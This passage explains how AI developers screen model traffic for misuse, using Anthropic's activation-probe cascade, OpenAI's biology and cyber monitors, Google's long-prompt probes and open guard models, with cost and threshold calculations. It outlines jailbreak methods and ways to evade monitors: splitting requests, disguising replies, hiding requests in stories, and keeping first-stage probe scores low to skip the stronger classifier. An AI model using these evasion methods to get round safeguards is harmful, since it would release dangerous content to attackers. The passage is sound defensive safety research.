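In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two kinds of attack that often got past the first system. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately, so the input classifier doesn't flag them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the prompt.

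The exchange classifier does what both earlier classifiers did, and it detects both classes of attack more easily because it reads the prompt and reply together. When the model starts to answer a request that the attacker split into pieces, it often puts the pieces back together. A disguised reply is also easier to recognise next to the instructions that set up the disguise.

The researchers found that their ordinary input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, already worked well on whole exchanges, so they used it without further training. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and did the same for a version of the older pair. With these thresholds, paid red teamers found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per query against the exchange classifier as against the older pair. The two systems guarded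 different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but this probably matters little, because most of the protection in Anthropic's earlier tests came from the classifiers.

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the pair. The old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku, and Haiku now had to process the replies as well. The increase would have been larger without caching, which stores the processed prompt so that the classifier does not start from scratch with each new batch of tokens. It is still surprisingly large, given that prompts in Anthropic's earlier sample were about thirty times as long as replies. The researchers do not break the increase down. If the pair still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the exchange classifier would have added about 36%.

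### A first stage that can flag freely

Almost all traffic is harmless, so a system that runs its best classifier on everything spends most of its classification budget checking harmless exchanges. A cascade avoids this. It screens all traffic with a cheap classifier and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.

When a system has one classifier, a flag means a refusal, so the developer has to set the threshold high enough that harmless conversations rarely exceed it. In a cascade, a flag from the first stage only sends the exchange to a second classifier, and the reply continues if that classifier finds nothing wrong. Anthropic could therefore set its first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data. About 10% of ordinary traffic also exceeded that threshold, which would be far too much to refuse. The low threshold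 also makes a weaker model sufficient for the first stage, because the second stage can distinguish dangerous questions from difficult but legitimate ones.

The cost of a cascade follows a simple formula, given by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study that tried out many of the ideas in the redesign:

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂.

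C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute needed to run each stage on an exchange, and f is the fraction of harmless exchanges that reach the second stage. (Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total.) In the cascade that Anthropic built next, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second-stage model, and f was about 0.1. With C₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Running the second stage on every exchange would take more than twice as much compute.

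Anthropic reports that this cascade was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Using a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with more efficient software in the second stage cut the cost threefold, and the cascade itself contributed a further factor of about two.

Under this formula, even if f fell to zero, Anthropic would still have to pay for a language model to read all traffic in the first stage. Large further savings therefore required a first stage that cost almost nothing.

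### A score from the model's own activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These encode what the model has extracted from the text so far, and the model uses them to choose the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The probe can be very simple because the guarded model has already processed the text.

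Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a_t is the list of activations at token t, from all the layers joined end to end, the score is

z_t = w · a_t + b.

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant, both learned in training. The score z_t is a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 4 means about 98%, and a logit of −4 means about 2%. The probe uses the activations at only one token, but those activations depend on all the earlier tokens, including the prompt, so its score reflects the whole exchange so far.

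Scores from single tokens are noisy, so during training Anthropic averages each one with the fifteen before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16.

Suppose fifteen tokens in a harmless reply score −4 and one, perhaps the name of a chemical, scores 6. On its own, that token would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average over all sixteen tokens is −3.4, which gives about 3%. If all sixteen tokens score 2, the average is 2, which gives 88%. A single odd token therefore has little effect on the average, while sustained evidence of harm raises it.

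In deployment, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average instead. Each new average is α times the latest score plus (1 − α) times the previous average, so the system stores only one number between tokens rather than sixteen. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their earlier probe, which gives the latest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

### Why ordinary training misleads a probe

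The probe learns from one label per exchange, so the earlier problem of shared openings applies. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, texts A and B begin with the same harmless passage, but only A turns harmful, so A is labelled 1 and B is labelled 0.

Until the texts diverge, the probe receives the same input for both, so it must give both the same probability of harm, p. The usual loss at each token of the opening is −ln(p) for text A, which turns harmful, and −ln(1 − p) for text B, which does not. Their sum is smallest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the score for a harmless opening towards 0.5. This is a correct forecast, because half of the texts that begin this way turn harmful. But the system needs to detect whether the text is already harmful, and the opening contains nothing it should stop.

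Anthropic's solution is to give some tokens more weight than others in the loss:

loss = Σ w_t × BCE(y, p_t), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ).

BCE is the same measure of error as before, y is the label of the whole exchange, and p_t is the probability that corresponds to z̄_t. The sum in the denominator covers all the scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. This weighting is called a softmax, and it gives most of the weight to tokens with high scores. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour those tokens. When τ is near zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

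Suppose texts A and B each have 100 scored tokens, and the first 80, the opening, are the same in both. The probe scores the endings correctly, at 4 for text A and −4 for text B. It could score the opening as harmless, at −4, or as undecided, at 0. The table gives the average loss over the two texts in each case.

| Score for the shared opening | Ordinary loss (all tokens equal) | Softmax-weighted loss |
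|---|---|---|
| −4 (harmless) | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Giving the opening an undecided score of 0 produces a lower ordinary loss, but correctly scoring it as harmless, at −4, produces a much lower weighted loss. In text A, an opening at −4 gets only about 0.1% of the total weight, so its mismatch with the label adds almost nothing to the weighted loss. In text B, an opening at 0 has the highest scores in the text and gets over 99% of the weight, so the weighted loss includes almost the full penalty for the undecided score.

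Scoring every token of a harmful text as harmless still gives a high loss. If every token of text A scored −4, they would all have equal weight and the loss would be 4.02. The weighting also penalises false alarms heavily. In a harmless text with 99 tokens at −4 and one at 4, the ordinary loss is 0.06, but the weighted loss is 3.89. This penalty suits the system because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

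The weights have to depend on the sign of the score as well as its size. If confident scores in either direction got more weight, an opening confidently scored as harmless would count heavily against the probe in text A, and the original problem would return.

Anthropic also trained probes with the running maximum from its first output classifier, both in its plain form and with the gradual changeover that had made training stable. The softmax-weighted loss combined with averaging beat both, probably because a running maximum corrects only the highest-scoring token so far, while the softmax spreads the correction over all high-scoring tokens.

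*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which tested probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, uses a similar weighting to combine the token scores into one verdict on a complete text. Anthropic applies the weights to the losses instead, so the probe still gives a separate verdict at each token, which is necessary to stop a reply partway through.

Another way to deal with shared openings is to label the training data more finely. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. A language model divides each training conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labels each chunk separately. The shared opening of texts A and B would then be labelled "harmless" in both. Training still uses a version of Anthropic's softmax weighting, but within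 each chunk.

In matched comparisons, a probe trained on chunk labels was much better at picking out harmful requests than one trained on a single label per conversation. It scored 0.90 compared with 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained on whole-conversation labels was slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm, at 0.958 compared with 0.947. Whole-conversation labels may therefore be good enough for a system that ends the conversation at the first flag. Chunk labels matter more if the developer wants the probe's harm score to fall again when the model refuses, so that the conversation can continue.

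### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

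Besides adding computation, a probe can slow a system's output. Alfano and colleagues measured this delay in a working system that held back each token until the probe had scored it. Their probe has only about 350,000 parameters but is more complex than a linear probe because it carries a memory from token to token. When it shared a graphics processor with the model and 64 people were using the system at once, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced the loss in tokens per second to 0.6%, but the system then needed five processors instead of four.

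A developer can also reuse more of the guarded model's computation than a linear probe does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the model's last layer to classify prompts about biological weapons. In their illustrative example, this used 4% as much compute as running the guarded model, yet it performed slightly better than a separate classifier that used about 25%. Their moving-average probe used almost no extra compute and performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. The probe was the best first stage for a cascade when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the compute of its second stage, a full-sized classifier.

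Anthropic has since added another check, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. The results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply, but it includes the type of harm and a reason, which a probe's score does not, as well as a priority for human review.

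### How well the probe detects attacks

Anthropic trained its main experimental probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The training exchanges came from the synthetic data used for the text classifiers, and using more than a quarter of them did not improve the results. A larger classifier supplied graded labels, such as "probably harmful", though yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

The researchers compared the probe with the two text classifiers from their cascade, setting all three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red teamers, none of whom had contributed training data, tried to get harmful CBRN information. The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the one built from Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would be a serious drawback if it made the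 final decision alone.

A probe trained with neither averaging nor softmax weighting had the highest attack success rate (ASR). Adding either one lowered the ASR, and adding both lowered it most. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, while much shorter or longer windows gave worse results. A long window presumably dilutes a short harmful passage just as it dilutes a false alarm.

The number of layers the probe used also made a large difference. With activations from all the layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers always gave a worse result. The extra layers add little computation, because the model computes their activations anyway.

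The 1.4% may be somewhat too low. The researchers graded each complete reply but counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user would already have read something harmful. They also used stored attacks from red teamers who had not been trying to beat this probe.

The test is also weak evidence about very long conversations, because the researchers cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens. Length is a known difficulty for simple probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested linear probes on prompts to one of Google's models, including prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the requests for help with cyberattacks in long prompts, because the harmless text around them lowered the average. Taking the highest value of a moving average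 reduced the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score.

Unlike Anthropic's probes, Google's used a single layer, took only prompts as input and were trained only on short texts, so the two may fail at different rates. In a cascade, a false alarm on a long document uses some extra computation but does not lead directly to a refusal. Missed attacks in long documents are the greater worry because no later stage would catch them.

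### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

Anthropic got the best results by combining the probe with a text classifier. The researchers tested different pairs on the same red-team exchanges, taking a weighted average of each pair's logits. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, even though that pair takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights for the probe and Haiku did nearly as well.

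Averaging helps most when two classifiers make different mistakes. To check this, the researchers compared how each classifier's scores ranked the exchanges. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

The researchers conclude that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers miss, but they do not say what those signals are. One plausible explanation is that the guarded model has to decode a disguised request before answering it, so its activations may contain the real meaning even when a smaller classifier cannot work it out from the text. However, the probe can only add up weighted activations, while a text classifier can use many layers of its own to judge whether a technical answer is permitted.

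When classifiers make different mistakes, a cascade of them can also be more accurate than the best one alone, even without averaging. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes found this with their cascades. The system flagged a harmless exchange only if it scored above both thresholds, so the first stage removed many false alarms that the second would have raised. When the first threshold was low enough, the first stage removed few real attacks.

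It is less clear whether probes are harder to fool. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output much more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Later red teaming of the production system found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, which favours the more optimistic view. But the red teamers attacked the probe and the text classifier together, so the result does not show how the probe would have done alone.

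### The system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5

The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe uses a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

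The system refuses if the final score exceeds a second threshold. The earlier cascade discarded the first stage's score after using it to sort exchanges. Keeping the probe's score takes no extra computation and helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final score flagged about 1% of those exchanges, or 0.05% of all traffic.

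The formula explains most of the reduction in compute. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 × C₂, compared with 0.43 × C₂ for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches Anthropic's figure. The table compares all four systems, with the original pair's compute set to 100.

| System | Reads all traffic | Reads suspicious traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
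| Separate input and output classifiers | Haiku 3.5 on prompts, a smaller model on replies | None | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Haiku 3.5 | None | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A model about a third the size of the second stage | Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 |
| Production system | Probe | Haiku 4.5, combined with the probe | 3.5 |

The production system thus needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4's traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

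These details describe the system at the start of 2026. Anthropic tested three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons between April and September of that year, according to a roadmap update (Anthropic, 2026).

Suppose, using invented scores, that the system sends an exchange to the second stage when the probe score exceeds −1 and refuses when the final score exceeds 1. A user hides a request for restricted chemistry inside a story. While the reply is only a story, the averaged probe score stays near −4 and the user reads each token as it arrives. When the reply turns into a procedure, the score rises to −0.5 and the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, which scores it 3. The final score is 0.55 × (−0.5) + 0.45 × 3, or about 1.08, so the system stops the reply.

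A chemistry student asks how factories prevent leaks of a toxic gas. The technical vocabulary raises the probe score to 0.5, which is higher than the score for the harmful story. The Haiku classifier classifies it as an ordinary safety question and gives it −3. The final score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × (−3), or about −1.08, so the student receives the whole answer. With the probe alone, any threshold low enough to stop the story would also have blocked the answer to the student.

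Suppose that another attacker finds a better disguise, and the probe score never rises above −2. The Haiku classifier would have given this exchange a 6, bringing the final score to 1.6 and triggering a refusal. But the exchange never reaches the second stage, so the attacker gets the answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that an attacker who can reliably get low scores from the first stage of a cascade never has to face the stronger classifier.

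Anthropic could guard against such attacks by lowering the first threshold to, say, −3. This would send more harmless exchanges to the second stage, which uses nearly all of the system's compute. If the share of traffic sent there doubled from 5.5% to 11%, the system would use roughly twice as much compute, which is still only about a twentieth of what the single exchange classifier used.

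## Screening at OpenAI and Google and in open guard models

OpenAI and Google also use a low-compute check to select what goes to a more compute-intensive one. OpenAI's first check mainly detects subjects such as biology, and the probes Google has described examine only the prompt. Developers without such a system can use an open guard model, a classifier that anyone can download and run alongside their own model.

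### OpenAI's topic classifier and monitor

The GPT-5 system card (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes a system that screens all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning versions for biological threats. A fast classifier determines only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a monitor, which is a slower reasoning model, judges the content and decides whether the user may see the reply.

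The monitor uses a written classification of biological threats. The most serious category, which has hardly any legitimate use, is help with making weapons, such as help with evading checks on synthetic DNA orders. The next most serious is practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating agents. This work is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, and the monitor is meant to catch it even when the purpose might be a vaccine. The monitor allows general explanations of the science.

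The system checks the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final reply. When a flagged user reaches GPT-5 through another company's software, OpenAI may hold back each reply until the monitor has cleared it. In other cases, it runs the monitor while the model writes and cuts the reply off if necessary.

For each stage, OpenAI reports recall (the share of the target content that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, but on a deliberately difficult test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. The monitor would probably catch more than 83.8% of plainly dangerous requests. Its precision in service could also be quite different, because dangerous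 and borderline requests are both much rarer in real traffic.

The monitor checks only the conversations that the topic classifier flags. If the classifier also flags 96.0% of dangerous conversations, the two stages together would catch about 80% of cases as hard as those in the test (0.960 × 0.838). However, the system has several chances to flag a conversation, since the reply may be recognisably about biology even if the prompt looks innocent.

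The monitor did better against jailbreaks that red teamers found. Nineteen red teamers with doctorates in biological fields spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these gave specific, practically useful information, and that the monitor would have blocked all three. In a larger campaign on the red-teaming platform Gray Swan, participants submitted 277 successful attacks from 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

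The phrase "would have blocked" suggests that OpenAI checked these attacks against the monitor afterwards, so the attackers had no chance to revise the ones it caught. AISI had more information, including the monitor's design and its chain of thought, and found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI says that anyone developing that jailbreak in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account.

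### Looking for a topic or for a jailbreak

Identifying a conversation's topic is easier than identifying harm. If a student asks how vaccines work and an attacker hides a request for dangerous biology inside a story, the topic classifier sends both conversations to the monitor because both are about biology. The monitor clears the student and has a chance to stop the attacker. The story may hide the attacker's purpose, but to avoid being sent to the monitor, the attacker has to disguise the subject itself, for example with code words.

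A first stage trained to recognise jailbreaks could catch familiar ones on any subject, including subjects nobody had thought to screen, and it would not send the student's question to the second stage. But it would miss plainly worded harmful requests, which need no jailbreak if the model's own refusals fail, and it could miss jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. Anthropic's probe instead estimates whether the exchange is harmful. This lets it pass most innocent biology questions without sending them to the second stage, but harm is harder to judge than whether an exchange involves a particular topic or a jailbreak.

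Topic screening takes more compute when the topic is more common. In the cascade formula, f becomes roughly the share of all traffic that concerns the topic, plus the topic classifier's mistakes. That share is probably small for biology but much harder to keep small for cyberattacks, because many people use these models to write and debug ordinary software.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

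By the time of GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI was using the same two stages to screen for cyberattacks. It had also added activation probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. Some of these probes help detect the topic alongside the older text classifiers, and a flag from any one of them sends the conversation to the monitor.

Other probes detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content, and OpenAI uses these only in higher-risk settings. When one of them flags a reply, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, and resumes if it is not. The pause limits how much harmful text reaches the user, and a false alarm causes only a short wait.

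OpenAI also uses the monitor to enforce a stricter rule than the one it trains into the model. The monitor blocks some dual-use help that the model might otherwise give, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments, so a blocked reply does not always indicate an attempted jailbreak. Vetted researchers can apply for access with some of these blocks removed.

OpenAI reports a recall for the whole system of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The test set mixed borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. It differs from the test set for GPT-5's monitor, so the rise from 83.8% to 94.8% doesn't measure progress. OpenAI doesn't report precision with these figures, so they don't show how much harmless work the system blocks.

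The prompt and reply checks miss many of the same cases. In biology, the system caught 87.7% of cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the reply. If the misses were independent, only 1.3% of cases would escape both checks (0.123 × 0.103), but 5.2% did. In cybersecurity, the prompt check caught 74.9% and the reply check 79.8%. Independent misses would leave about 5%, but 19.4% escaped, so the prompt check added less than one percentage point to what the reply check caught alone. These comparisons assume that the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it, which OpenAI does not state explicitly.

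AISI's results also suggest that cybersecurity is the weaker area. In every round of testing GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, though it had inside information that an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same screening for misuse and introduces a monitor for actions the model takes without the user's authorisation. The card includes an outside test by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

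The 66.2% is surprisingly low compared with OpenAI's own 94.8% for GPT-5.6. Detection rates depend heavily on what the evaluator thinks should be detected, and the two organisations used different requests and different criteria. SecureBio also notes that the replies it did not count as refusals varied widely in risk.

Tests of the next model show that the classifiers can add protection when refusal training fails. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. The versions with full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. However, SecureBio only tested requests that the system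 should block and did not make a sustained attempt to get around the classifiers.

At OpenAI, a flag can also affect the user's account. Depending on the product and the pattern of behaviour, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, tighten its settings, suspend it, ban it, or suggest that the user apply for vetted access. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

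### Google's probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also designed new probes for very long prompts, on which their linear probes had done badly. The long test prompts, written for Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined a request with entire codebases and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Training probes on long prompts works, but the activations don't fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts. The researchers therefore looked for probe designs that would work on long prompts after training on short ones.

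They started from an attention probe, which learns which tokens to concentrate on. A small network first turns the activations at each token j into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. The probe then calculates

score = Σ e^(q·y_j) × (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j).

Here v·y_j measures how harmful the token looks, and q·y_j determines how much weight it gets. Both q and v are learned. A probe has several pairs of q and v, called heads, and adds up their scores.

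This works well on short prompts but fails on long ones, because many unimportant tokens can together outweigh a few important ones. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens and each gets about 400 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request receives about 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 4% in a 900,000-token prompt.

One of the new designs, MultiMax, takes the highest value of v·y_j for each head instead of an average, so surrounding text cannot dilute the score. However, it wrongly flags long harmless prompts more often. The rolling attention probe is a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.

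The researchers also applied AlphaEvolve to the problem. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and produced one similar to MultiMax on its own. The table compares these designs with the two linear probes mentioned earlier and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompts.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed |
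|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

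The new designs largely solve the problem with long prompts. The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed fewer attacks in long prompts than Gemini 2.5 Flash did and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Disguised requests are still a serious weakness. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and the researchers checked that the replies were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts. The linear probe with a moving average missed 14.2%, but it also flagged about three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

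The researchers' choice of threshold partly explains the high miss rates. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They ranked the classifiers by a score that uses the same weights, so a probe can score well while missing many attacks. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

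Google's researchers then combined the probe with a language model. The system treats very low probe scores as harmless and very high ones as harmful, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. In Anthropic's production system, by contrast, the probe never blocks an exchange without a second check. Google's combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

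Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. They do not describe what happens after a probe flags something, except that it triggers some "misuse mitigation". Their error rates do not apply to Gemini 4, because they tested probes on an earlier model and a probe must be trained on the activations of the model it guards.

### Open guard models

Later open guard models followed the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard (2023), which is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further trained on about 14,000 labelled prompts and replies. It classifies a prompt or a reply as "safe" or "unsafe" using a list of six kinds of unsafe content, such as violence and criminal planning. The list is part of the model's input, so users can replace it with their own. Llama Guard 4 (2025) also accepts images.

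Later guards offer more control. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason through a policy supplied by the user before giving a label, and OpenAI describes the monitor in GPT-5.6 as similar to them. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) has one version that judges complete text and another that scores each token as the model writes. It adds a "controversial" label, which services can treat as safe or unsafe depending on how strict they are. Among these guards, HaloGuard follows Anthropic's method most closely.

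High benchmark scores for these guards can be misleading. The 2025 comparison in which smaller versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma outscored larger ones tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

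Harder prompts may explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy, but if they explained all of it, Granite Guardian should have lost more accuracy too. Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the benchmark prompts or very similar ones, which would make its 91.0% a poor guide to unfamiliar attacks. With some prompts, Granite Guardian and a guard from Nvidia produced harmful content instead of classifying the request.

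Attackers can download an open guard model as easily as developers can and test as many prompts as they like on their own computers, where nobody will notice failed attempts or close their accounts. A service can make this testing less useful by retraining its copy of the guard or keeping its choice of guard secret.

Publishing a guard also reveals little about how its developer screens its own products. Llama Guard's weights are public, but they do not show which classifiers Meta runs on its own assistant, what thresholds it uses, or what happens after a classifier flags something. xAI discloses less about its classifiers than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Its model card for Grok 4 (2025) mentions filters on prompts about biological and chemical weapons but gives few details about how xAI built them.

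The figures in the last column of this table come from different tests and cannot rank the systems.

| Developer and system | What the classifiers read | Stages | After a flag | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompt and reply together | Probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | Refuses or stops the reply | One serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts |
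| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Prompts and replies | Topic classifiers, then a reasoning monitor | Blocks the reply and may act against the account | Caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity |
| Google, probes tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt only | Probe, with a language model for uncertain scores | Unspecified "misuse mitigation" | Probe alone missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of attacks hidden in stories |
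| Alibaba, Qwen3Guard 8B | Prompt or reply | One | Left to the operator | 91.0% accuracy on public prompts, 33.8% on new ones |
| Meta, Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompt or reply | One | Left to the operator | 48.4% in the same comparison |

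## How strict to make the classifier, and what false alarms cost

All these systems compare a score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a classifier whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly. A developer that announces fewer false alarms may have improved the classifier, or it may have raised the threshold or changed the rules about what to block, both of which let more through.

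### Setting the threshold on ordinary conversations

Attackers keep changing their methods, so developers can't know in advance how many attacks a threshold will miss, but they can measure how often it would interrupt ordinary users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did this with the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. In a set of a million conversations, their 0.1% refusal rate would put the threshold just below the thousandth-highest score. Nobody has to label the conversations, as long as nearly all of them are harmless.

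The same setting can give different results in production. With thresholds set this way, the researchers' version of the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of Anthropic's production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. An average over ordinary conversations is also a poor guide to how often specialists are blocked. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations, about nine times the average for all conversations.

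### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful exchanges are so rare that most of the exchanges even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones. The table shows the results at two false-positive rates.

| | 0.05% false positives | 0.38% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 95 |
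| Harmless exchanges blocked | About 5,000 | About 38,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 2% | About 0.25% |

A reviewer checking every flag would read about 54 exchanges for each harmful one at the lower rate, and about 400 at the higher rate. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a developer that closed accounts after one flag would mostly close those of innocent people.

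Both columns have 95 catches, so they describe two classifiers of different quality. A single classifier would catch more at the stricter setting. If the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier that catches 95 at a false-positive rate of 0.05% would catch about 99 at 0.38%. It would also block 33,000 more harmless exchanges, or over 8,000 for each extra catch.

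Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless exchange, M the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability that a given exchange is harmful. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and allowing has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

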